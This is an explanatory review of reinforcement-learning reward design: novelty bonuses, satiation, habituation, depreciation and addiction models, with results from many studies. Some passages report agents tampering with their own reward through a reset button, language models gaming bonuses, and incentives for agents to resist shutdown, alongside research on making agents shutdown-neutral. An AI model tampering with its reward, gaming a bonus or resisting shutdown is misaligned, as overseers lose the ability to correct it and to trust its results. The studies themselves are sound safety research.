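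They also compared SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains separate policies for exploring and for the task, on a set of puzzles called DeepSea. DeRL's best version did better on a small puzzle (0.95 against 0.78, where the maximum is about 1), and SOFE's did better on the largest (0.42 against 0.10). The scores varied a lot, and SOFE's advantage came from only one of the three learning algorithms tested. With the other two, SOFE scored 0.13 or less on the three largest puzzles.

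SOFE makes an agent better at collecting the bonus, which doesn't necessarily make it better at the task. In the corridor, an agent that could see the lap count might stop after seven laps instead of 21, but it would still run those seven laps for the bonus.

### Bonuses that grow with neglect

An agent may also need to recheck things it already knows, because the environment can change. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes an agent for this purpose called Dyna-Q+, which learns partly from simulated steps in its own model of the environment. In these simulations, it adds a bonus of

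κ√τ

to the reward for an action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last really tried that action in that state. With κ = 0.001, the bonus is 0.002 after four steps and 1 after a million. It drops to zero when the agent tries the action and then starts growing again, much as hunger returns after a meal.

Sutton and Barto tested Dyna-Q+ in a maze where a shorter route opened after 3,000 steps. Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, but the same agent without the bonus never did. However, Dyna-Q+ never stops checking for changes, which wastes time if there are none.

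### Novelty, or things that used to be new?

An agent trained with a novelty bonus might pursue novelty in general, or it might pursue particular places that were once new. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a reader who buys a book from a corner shop, finishes it within a week and goes straight back for another. The shop has become more attractive because it supplies new books, though the reader doesn't want the same book again.

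A simple value-based learner, by contrast, stores a value for each place but doesn't record whether the place is still novel. After it reads the book, the book's stored value stays high for a while, so the learner goes back to it. It stops going back once that value falls to match the faded novelty bonus.

Ady and colleagues study specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. They identify five properties:

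- It is directed at something the learner knows it doesn't know.
- It stops when the learner finds the answer.
- The learner chooses to enter situations that arouse it.
- It is short-lived.
- It contributes to coherent learning over the long term.

They built three of these properties into a small reinforcement learning agent in a grid world. The agent headed for a specific target when something aroused its curiosity, and over time it came to prefer the places where that happened. This shows that a machine can combine a passing interest in each book with a lasting preference for the shop. But because they designed the agent this way, its behavior is not evidence that an ordinary novelty bonus would produce these properties.

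Researchers can test whether a rat is pursuing water by moving the water. They could test whether an agent is pursuing novelty in a similar way, by changing which places are new and watching where it goes. The colour-changing mazes come close to this test. Every episode had a new maze, so no location could have gained value from earlier bonuses, yet Never Give Up still explored well. It had therefore learned something more general than a preference for certain places. But an agent could produce the same behaviour by following a rule such as "follow each branch to its end, then back up", without representing novelty as an aim.

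### When a bonus breaks a bad habit

A novelty bonus can also stop an agent's repetitive behavior caused by another reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) provide the best evidence in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. They trained six kinds of neural network, five with memory, and ran each combination of network, task and bonus ten times.

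In their main task, MysteryPath, an agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, so it must remember where the path went. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 128 steps. The researchers also tried three variations on this reward. The table shows the percentage success rates of two of the networks, with and without an episodic bonus called E3B. This bonus is larger when an observation is unlike earlier ones in the same episode.

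| Reward | GRU, no bonus | GRU, bonus | GatedDeltaNet, no bonus | GatedDeltaNet, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 14 | 18 | 17 | 63 |
| Goal, with a small penalty for each step off the path | 0 | 17 | 0 | 58 |
| Goal, plus a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 3 | 18 | 2 | 62 |
| Goal, plus 0.1 for progress along the path | 31 | 18 | 67 | 65 |

The third row closely resembles the corridor problem. Re-entering a known square earned about 0.0008. At the γ of 0.995 that Malegaonkar and colleagues used, even an endless stream of these rewards is worth only 0.16, while reaching the goal at the last possible moment is worth 0.53. Going for the goal was therefore the better policy, but without a bonus, the agents almost never learned it. With the bonus, GatedDeltaNet again performed about as well as it did when the goal was the only reward.

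The penalty in the second row did not change the best policy either, because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. But the agents learned to avoid the penalty by wandering until time ran out among squares they already knew were safe. A second bonus, NovelD, fixed this for GatedDeltaNet just as well as E3B did. NovelD was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so it can't have worked simply by outweighing the penalty for a wrong step. Malegaonkar and colleagues think it stopped the agent from stagnating, after which the agent could discover the goal's reward.

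Exploring helped only networks that could remember what they found. When the goal was the only reward, adding E3B lowered the network without memory from 6% to 0%. In a second task, where the agent had to look at a cue and remember it until it reached a distant junction, the bonus raised GRU from 50% (chance) to 92%. In a third task, where the agent had to repeat a dictated sequence backwards, the bonuses made almost no difference because the agent's actions could not affect what it heard.

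In the last row of the table, the task reward already encouraged the right kind of progress, and adding the E3B bonus lowered the success of four of the five networks with memory. The bonus gave them a competing reward at every step.

### Taking the bonus back

Malegaonkar and colleagues note that neither of their bonuses is potential-based, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the best. A designer can restore the guarantee by cancelling all the bonuses when the episode ends. For a bonus b given at step k, the designer subtracts b/γ^(T−k) at the final step T to make up for the discounting in between.

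For the agent that runs seven laps at γ = 0.99, the final deduction is 5.16, which leaves 4.84 of the goal's reward of 10. Its return falls to 6.89, the same as if the laps had earned no reward. Going straight to the goal is still worth 9.14, so it becomes the best policy.

The deduction works only if the episode ends. At γ = 0.999, an agent that circled forever would collect bonuses worth about 27 and never receive the deduction, so the designer also needs a time limit that triggers it. The correction preserves the optimal policy, but the bonuses can still affect behavior during learning. The learner gets each bonus immediately and the deduction much later, so it may keep circling until it learns to attribute the deduction to its earlier actions. This delay is partly why the method is useful, since the bonus would not encourage exploration if the learner accounted for the deduction from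 the start.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model settle on a few ways of answering, and several groups have tried novelty bonuses to counter this. Counting how often an answer has appeared is difficult because two long answers are almost never identical. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried converting each answer into a short code and counting the codes. Most answers received the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts could not distinguish different lines of reasoning.

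They then used the model's own surprise at its answer:

B = −(1/T) · Σ log π(token)

This is the average negative log-probability of the answer's T tokens, which equals the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. A model can always earn more of this bonus by writing improbable text, including nonsense, so Dai and colleagues capped it at a fraction of the task reward. They also reduced the bonus's weight during training and compared several schedules on a model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of maths problems.

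| Bonus schedule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant weight | 48.2 |
| Steady decline | 48.7 |
| Slow, then faster, then slow decline | 49.7 |
| Full strength early, then abrupt removal | 50.6 |

A bonus that never faded gave no benefit on average, and the model's behaviour kept fluctuating. The designers had to make the bonus fade, which a count bonus would have done automatically.

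*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how often a model has produced a state. Each time the state occurs, the method flips a set of virtual coins, scores heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains a second network to predict the results from the state. The network's best prediction for each coin is the average of its flips for that state. After one visit, the average is 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits, the square averages 1/n, so the size of the network's output can be used to roughly estimate the count. The network also gives similar outputs for similar states, so the exact text doesn't have to recur.

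The bonus raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 40.5% to 42.2% with GRPO, and from 42.2% to 44.9% with a related algorithm, DAPO. Zhang and colleagues had to remove credit for repetition, needless code and rare characters, which a model might write just to earn the bonus.

Their results on database queries show how much training can reduce diversity. On the Spider test, the original model found at least one correct query in 16 attempts for 94.6% of the questions. After GRPO, this fell to 82.9%, although the model's single best guess was right more often. Adding the bonus raised the figure only to 85.6%.

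A novelty bonus did not help in one experiment. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. One version received an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved. Each model then had 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches. The original model solved 77 questions at least once, the version trained without the bonus solved 81, and the version trained with it solved 78.

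The comparison is weak because a hardware problem stopped the bonus run after 700 of its 1,000 steps. The run without a bonus had reached only 78 at step 850, so the missing steps could explain the whole difference. But Zhai and colleagues also suggest that the bonus had little to add, because the original model already produced about 40 different sequences of searches in its 64 attempts at each question.

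Changing the reward during training can even be useful. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction and added a new judging criterion every 100 steps, giving it half the total weight, to make reward hacking harder. The resulting stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed list of criteria, and the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. The new method also compared stories in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, which may account for part of the gain. The reward changed much more gradually than a novelty bonus does, because it followed a schedule and the old criteria continued to count.

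## Satiation and habituation: rewards that depend on what came before

A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, and a lifelong one never recovers. Satiation also shrinks a reward, because the agent has recently had it, but the reward can recover. A meal is worth little to an animal that has just eaten and a lot to the same animal a day later. Satiation may limit compulsive repetition, since each repeat should bring less reward than the last, but the reason to repeat can return when hunger does.

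### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of animal motivation in which reward is relief from need. An animal has several needs, such as food, water and warmth, each with an ideal level. Its drive, D, measures how far its internal state h is from those levels, and the reward for a step is the fall in drive:

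r(t) = D(h(t)) − D(h(t+1))

A step that increases the drive has a negative reward. In a simple version, hunger runs from 0 to 1 and the drive is hunger squared. A meal that cuts hunger from 1 to 0.5 earns 0.75, and a second meal that cuts it from 0.5 to 0 earns only 0.25. In Keramati and Gutkin's general formula, a strong need can also reduce the reward for satisfying another.

Suppose the loop in the corridor example ends at food instead of a fixed reward of 1. Hunger starts at 0, grows by 0.25 per step up to a maximum of 1, and returns to 0 when the agent eats. The table compares rewarding relief from hunger with a simpler design that rewards only the meal.

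| Step of the lap | Hunger after the step | Drive | Reward for relief | Reward for eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1875 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | −0.3125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |

With the reward for relief, the rewards over a lap sum to zero, or slightly less at γ = 0.99 because the gain comes after the losses. The best policy is to go straight to the goal, which returns 8.16 even though the agent gets hungry on the way. With the reward for eating only, endless laps are worth 13.9 and the goal 9.14, so the best policy is to circle. Both designs make a meal worth less soon after another meal, but only the first also penalizes the agent for getting hungry again, which removes the positive cycle.

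An animal can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that it uses taste and smell to estimate the relief. They simulate an older experiment that fits this idea. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, and stopped once they had drunk enough. Other animals never learned to peck a key that delivered the same amount of water directly to the stomach. In this theory, reward depends on the estimate, which can be wrong. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, which tastes like food but relieves no need.

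### A cap on the total

The rewards for relief mostly cancel when they are added up. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. D₁ enters the return once with a weight of −1, as the end of the first step, and once with a weight of γ, as the start of the second. That leaves −(1−γ)D₁, and the same happens at every later step. Over an episode of T steps, the return is

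D₀ − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)·D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)·D_T

The drive is never negative, so the return can never exceed D₀. An agent cannot collect more relief than the need it started with.

The middle term is a penalty at each step for being in need. If the agent runs forever with γ below 1, the last term vanishes, and the policy with the highest return is the one that keeps the discounted total of the drive lowest. Seeking reward and keeping the body stable are then the same objective, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem. At γ = 1 the middle term disappears, so an animal that starved all day would get the same return as one that stayed fed, as long as both ended the day full.

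The formula closely resembles potential-based shaping. With a potential of −D, shaping gives a reward of D(before) − γD(after). The reward for relief leaves out the γ, which adds a penalty of (1−γ)D(after) at every step. That omission was a mistake in the shaping example, but here it gives the agent its reason to keep its needs low.

Some researchers think bounded rewards like this one are safer. In the blog post *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most biological aims involve getting enough of something, not as much as possible, and that an agent with a bounded and fairly easy aim has much less reason to gather power and resources. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how an agent trained on such a reward will behave.

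### An agent that can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this by giving agents a bounded reward and an easy way to tamper with it. The experiments used two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed.

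The agent also has three needs, which it can observe: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and is relieved by the matching event. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and no policy can get a return above 0.75 from relief.

In some runs, Metoyer replaced an action that does nothing with one that sets all three needs to zero. This is a simple form of wireheading, because the agent changes the input to its reward function. The agent learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with γ = 0.99. Normalisation in the table means rescaling the learning signal within each batch of experience. Each setting had 20 runs, and a run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training.

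| Task | Need growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 | 0 |

In DoorKey, the agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, they solved it in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and in 0 of 20 with it. With the reset, agents given the reward for relief did worse in DoorKey than PPO did from the task reward alone, which solved it in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation on.

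Agents could have earned more by solving the task than by failing this way. An episode that doesn't solve the task returns at most 0.75. After the experiments, Metoyer searched for solutions on 200 layouts of each task and calculated their returns. Every layout had a solution that returned more than 0.75, and where agents had the reset, the best solutions found returned at least 1.46. Those solutions used the reset once or twice and then finished the task. The margin was smallest in DoorKey with needs growing by 1/20 per step, a rate at which Metoyer never trained agents with the reset. On 35 of the 200 layouts there, the shortest path returned 0.75 or less, and the agent had to drop the key and pick it up again once to earn more.

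The agents that failed had hardly learned anything. Their actions stayed close to random, and they usually found the key but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes. A random agent would press the reset on 14% of steps. The failed agents pressed it less often than that when needs grew slowly (6–10% of steps) and more often when needs grew faster (19–27%). They still collected 93–96% of the maximum return from relief.

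Metoyer suggests that near-random behaviour already earns almost all the available relief, so the agent uses the signal mainly to learn when to press. Frequent relief may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this explanation, but training records fit the first part. The typical agent reached the goal by chance after about 27,000 of its 2 million training steps, and most never learned to do it again. Of the 77 agents that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first.

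Charging for the reset fixed the problem in DoorKey:

| Cost per press | Runs solved (of 20) | Typical episode length near the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 22 steps |

Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 runs to succeed at a cost of 0.1 per press, but a rough calculation makes the actual result less surprising. At γ = 0.99, an agent that acts randomly and presses on one step in seven incurs a total cost of about 1.4 at 0.1 per press, which is more than all the relief is worth, but only 0.14 at 0.01 per press. Random behaviour therefore becomes a net loss at some cost per press between 0.01 and 0.1.

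The results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly all its settings fixed. One of those settings controls how strongly PPO favours random behaviour, which could matter a great deal here. The training code also did not detect doors opening during the first episode in each copy of the environment. This doesn't affect the cap, but it might affect the learning results. Metoyer speculates that a language model that grades itself could have the same problem, but has not tested one.

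### Repetition that loses reward

Even without the reset, some DoorKey agents kept picking up and dropping the key. With normalisation on, none of 20 runs ended this way when needs grew by 1/160 per step, compared with 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

These agents were losing reward, even though they behaved like agents stuck in a positive cycle. Picking up the key kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the agents' average return was −0.94, and every layout had a solution with a higher return than any agent achieved. So compulsive repetition can come from the learning process alone, even when the total reward for it is negative.

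The cap did help in one comparison. With normalisation off, no satiation agent settled into repeated pick-ups. When Metoyer replaced relief with a fixed bonus for every event, all 20 agents did, making about 297 pick-ups per episode.

The causes of the repetition remain unclear. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One of these was that agents get stuck because they discover the repeatable reward before the goal. If so, starting agents near the goal early in training should have helped, but 10 of 20 got stuck with this change, compared with 9 of 20 without it. A formula that combined need growth, γ and the size of the reward also failed to predict which agents would get stuck. The behaviour also did not carry over to KeyCorridor, where agents repeated pick-ups early in training but almost all of them then stopped.

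The prediction that returning needs would make agents hurry also failed. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved DoorKey after a median of 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs never grew back. Satiation apparently helped because it rewarded the key and the door at all, not because the needs returned.

### Measuring reward against expectations

People also get used to good things that meet no bodily need. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether this habit, and the related one of comparing what one has with what one wants, could help a learner. They gave Q-learning agents the reward

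w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃·(r − ρ)

Here r is the task reward and Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return from action a in state s. The second term represents habituation, because a reward counts for less once the agent expects it. The third term compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that led agents to collect the most task reward.

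The agents looked for food in a grid with walls, poison and traps. The table gives the average task reward for the best agent of each type.

| Environment | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
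| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Larger grid, random square after each meal | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helped by encouraging exploration. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives a reward of −0.9, so the agent learns to avoid empty squares it has visited and tries new ones. This changes learning but not the best policy, as is true of adding any constant to every reward in a task that never ends. Subtracting a fixed aspiration level ρ is potential-based shaping with a constant potential of ρ/(1−γ), so by Wiewiora's result it must be equivalent to raising every starting estimate by that amount. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison does more than high starting estimates would, but the difference they found probably reflects the starting values they tried.

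Habituation does change which policy is best. Once the estimates settle, the reward formula without the comparison term gives

(1 + w₂)·Q(s, a) = (w₁ + w₂)·r + γ·max Q(next state)

Apart from the scale of the rewards, these values match those of an ordinary learner with a discount factor of γ/(1+w₂). Habituation therefore makes an agent more short-sighted. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, setting w₂ to 0.2 gives an effective discount factor of 0.825, and the agent stops circling and walks to the goal. Setting w₂ to 1 lowers the factor to 0.495, and the agent circles again because it now discounts the distant goal too heavily.

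Lower estimates are useful when the world changes. In a four-square version of the task, the estimated value of the food's square reached 100 for the agent with only the task reward, 5 for the agent with comparison, and 1.04 for the agent with both terms. When the food moved, the first agent stayed at the empty square for a long time, while the agent with both terms soon left.

Comparison caused problems in the larger grid. In a simplified version of that task, agents returned to the starting area after every meal, and each visit lowered the estimates there. Some agents then began taking detours that delayed reaching the food, apparently because eating sent them back to squares with very low estimates. This aversion was temporary in the four-square version, which is consistent with a problem in learning rather than in the best policy. Adding habituation prevented the aversion.

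Dubey and colleagues use the adjusted reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, and by that measure an agent can do well while being constantly dissatisfied. They tested this with repeated choices among ten options with random payoffs. When the options were nearly equal, agents earned about 4,790 with or without comparison, but their adjusted reward was always lower with it. When the payoffs kept changing, agents did best by raising their aspiration level at every step. They earned 34,609, compared with 32,220 for agents using the task reward alone, though scores varied by about 10,000 between runs. Their adjusted reward kept falling throughout.

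The simulations don't show that the agents experienced dissatisfaction. The sign of an agent's reward is also weak evidence of what the agent pursues, because adding a constant to every reward can change the sign.

### Rewards that lose value after collection

A reward can also lose value while the agent holds it, as a car does after a dealer buys it. Dohmen and Trivedi (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets*, consider an agent that scores the current worth of everything it has collected at each step. Suppose each item keeps a fraction d of its worth per step. An item worth r at first then contributes

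r + γd·r + γ²d²·r + … = r/(1 − γd)

Every reward grows by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.9, the factor is 9.17. The value of circling the original loop forever rises from 24.6 to about 226, and the value of reaching the goal rises from 9.14 to about 84, so the agent still circles. Dohmen and Trivedi note that neither very fast nor very slow depreciation pushes an agent towards riskier choices, though one might expect either to do so. They prove a matching result for average reward.

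Depreciation differs from satiation because an old item losing value doesn't make the next one worth less. Depreciation can change behaviour if some items lose value faster than others. For example, the lap reward could last only one step while the goal reward kept 90% of its value each step, even after the episode ended. The goal would then be worth about 84 and the laps 24.6. Dohmen and Trivedi leave open the harder case in which the depreciation rate depends on the agent's state.

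### Making repeated episode lengths pay less

Reducing the reward for repetition can also be used to discourage agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that gets more reward in longer episodes has a reason to resist. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have preferences only between episodes of the same length. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that such preferences, together with some other conditions, make an agent neutral about how long it runs.

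A training method called DReST reduces the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses the same episode length. In a simplified version, each earlier use of a length multiplies the reward for using it again by 0.9. Over ten episodes with two possible lengths, an agent that always picks the same length earns 6.5 times the full reward for one episode, while an agent that picks evenly at random earns 8.0 times that reward on average. If the agent can't tell which lengths it picked before, choosing evenly at random is its best policy.

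In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural-network agents in grid worlds and to language models. The grid-world agents collect coins and can press a button to make the episode longer. The researchers measure neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length, and usefulness. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could collect in an episode of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

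An October 2026 update to *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that the order of the options partly caused the earlier language-model results. The researchers repeated the experiments with larger models, random option order and reasoning before each answer. The four retrained models, including Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, were neutral and useful in situations they had not seen in training. Compared with ordinary training, DReST raised the usefulness of grid-world agents on new grids by 11% with PPO and by 17% with A2C, another policy-gradient algorithm.

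Those percentages don't mean that the agents collected more coins overall. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example in which an episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, which gives it time to collect both coins on the grid. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral one presses it only half the time. If pressing gave access to a hundred times as many coins, the neutral agent would still press only half the time and still have a perfect usefulness score.

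The method is meant to cause some of this loss, because an agent that extends its episode whenever doing so increases its reward has a reason to avoid shutdown. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous ways, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments for expecting such resistance are incomplete.

### Control loops around reward

Millidge has a more ambitious use for satiation, which is to adjust an agent's aims after training. When an animal gets hungry, a simple control loop in its brain makes food more attractive, and its behaviour changes immediately. This happens even in insects, which have no cortex. Millidge concludes that some simple learning algorithm must let an outside system change what an agent pursues without retraining it. Designers could then weaken an aim the agent pursued too hard, or correct a reward that turned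 out to be wrong.

One candidate is to learn a separate value function for each kind of reward. For any fixed policy, the value of a weighted mix of rewards is the same mix of the separate values:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

A control loop can change the weights and get the new values immediately, but the rule holds only for a fixed policy. In the corridor at γ = 0.99, the best policy for the goal alone is worth 9.14 and the best for laps alone is worth 24.6. No agent can achieve their sum, 33.8, because endless laps never reach the goal. Millidge points to a restricted class of problems in which optimal policies combine exactly, and to signs that neural networks behave similarly, but calls the evidence at large scale speculative.

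Readers of the post raised other objections. One pointed out that a driver who mixes "turn left" with "turn right" goes straight on. Another asked why an ordinary agent couldn't treat hunger as part of its state, as Metoyer's agents did. Millidge replied that animals deprived of salt for the first time immediately seek salt water they used to dislike, so they can't have learned this from earlier experience of the need. A third reader thought the animals might be imagining how the salt would taste.

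The post reports no experiment testing whether a control loop would keep a capable agent in check, or whether such an agent would leave the loop alone. Millidge suspects that many people would remove their own loops if they could, so that they could enjoy pleasure without building up tolerance. Metoyer's agents only had to press a button.

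## Addiction models and rewards an agent can give itself

People with addictions often keep taking a drug long after they say they want to stop, even though satiation should make a repeated reward less attractive. One explanation is that drugs interfere with the temporal-difference error, a learning signal that measures whether things went better than expected.

### Why ordinary learning settles

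When a reward stays the same, the agent's estimate approaches it and the error shrinks towards zero, as it did on repeated walks down the corridor. The agent still receives the full reward but no longer learns from it.

Some brain cells behave in a similar way. Of the dopamine neurons recorded in monkeys in the 1990s, 55–80% fired more after an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and no differently when a reward came as predicted. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe how this led to the hypothesis that dopamine carries the temporal-difference error, but they also stress that many dopamine neurons don't fit the pattern.

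### A drug that always beats expectations

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expects the dose. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), represents this by changing the formula for the error:

δ = max( γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(current) + D, D )

R is the drug's ordinary reward, d is the delay before it arrives, and D is the dopamine surge that the drug produces directly. If D is 0 and the outcome isn't worse than expected, this is the usual temporal-difference error, except that Redish also discounts R.

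The max keeps the error from ever falling below D, so every dose raises the estimate a little more. If the formula only added D, the drug would act like a slightly larger reward, and the estimate would settle at R + D. The table uses R = 1 and D = 0.025 from one of Redish's simulations, with γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Doses or rewards so far | Ordinary reward of 1 | Drug, D added but no max | Drug, full formula |
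|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 13.43 |

For the first few doses, the drug hardly differs from an ordinary reward. Redish uses this to explain why casual use comes before compulsive use. In the simulations, agents with more drug experience were more likely to choose the drug over another reward, although they could still choose the other reward if it was large enough. Raising the price reduced drug-taking only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards.

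Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. A version of the model in which dopamine's effect shrinks by 1% with every dose kept all values finite and behaved similarly to the original.

The same fault could trap an agent in the corridor example. At γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal is worth 3.87, and running one lap first is worth 3.27. Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned both values, and the last step of each lap now adds an error of 0.025 that learning cannot cancel. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent would come to prefer the loop after about 70 laps, even though the rewards had not changed.

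### The blocking objection

The main objection to the model comes from an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and an experimenter then starts turning on a light with the tone. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. If a drug replaces the food, Redish's formula always leaves an error of at least D, so the rat should learn about the light. Redish therefore predicted that blocking would not occur with drugs. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking did occur.

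Defenders of the model have made two replies. In the first, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* that cocaine is a poor test because it slows the removal of dopamine but inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, while nicotine increases the brief bursts of activity thought to signal the prediction error. This defence is awkward because Redish built the model on assumptions about cocaine.

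The other reply is that only some animals become addicted, so an average over all animals can hide the effect. Jaffe and colleagues looked for it in 134 rats, which received either food or nicotine. Some rats first learned that one cue predicted the reward, and then all the rats experienced a second cue paired with the reward. In the test, rats could press a lever to turn on the second cue. The table shows the share of presses on that lever rather than on one that did nothing, so 0.5 means no preference.

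| Reward | First cue had predicted the reward | First cue had not |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine. However, neither nicotine group pressed significantly more than chance, so the nicotine rats may have learned too little about the second cue for blocking to show.

Jaffe and colleagues then picked out the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. Their score was 0.91 for that cue and 0.74 for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. The scores of the eight comparable food rats fell significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. In a later review, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) describes the high responders' results as exactly what the model predicted. That seems too strong, because with seven rats even a fairly large drop can fail to reach significance,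 and 0.74 is not far from 0.66.

There is better evidence that extra dopamine can prevent blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa cite an experiment in which researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats then learned about a cue that blocking would normally have made them ignore. This supports the idea that dopamine can act as an error signal, but it doesn't show that drugs produce an error that never goes away.

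Redish's formula also predicts that the value of a drug-taking action can't fall, even if the doses get smaller, because the error in the formula is never negative. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The remaining lever should have gained value, but the results did not fit that prediction. Redish again replies that most of the rats may not have been addicted.

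*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) retains the dopamine surge but limits its effect. Its model has several levels of decision-making, from abstract plans down to habitual movements, and each level helps to train the one below. The drug adds a fixed amount to the error at each level, so lower levels overvalue it more. Every estimate still settles eventually, and blocking can occur. In one simulation, the drug has an ordinary reward of about 10 and is eventually followed by a punishment of 16. The planning levels come to assign a negative value to taking the drug, while the habit levels still assign a positive one. That would explain why people might keep taking a drug they want to give up.

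The review *Disordered gambling* raises a different problem. Redish's model seems to make drugs uniquely addictive, but people also become addicted to gambling. Redish now treats addiction as a symptom with many possible causes. In a 2007 model of gambling by Redish and colleagues, a win raises the value of betting, but a loss can lead the learner to decide that it was in a different kind of situation. The loss then does little to lower that value, so betting can stay attractive without any drug.

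### A snake with a drug problem

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) built on the addiction model by training Q-learning agents to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed gave a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by one square. A "drug" gave k times that reward but lengthened the snake by u squares, which made the rest of the game harder.

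In one model of addiction, a policy is addictive if it pursues short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. The formal definition requires that eating the drug lead to a less valuable state than the alternative but still have the higher Q-value. This doesn't quite capture the idea, because a Q-value already includes future reward. If the estimates are right, eating the drug is the best choice at the agent's own discount factor γ.

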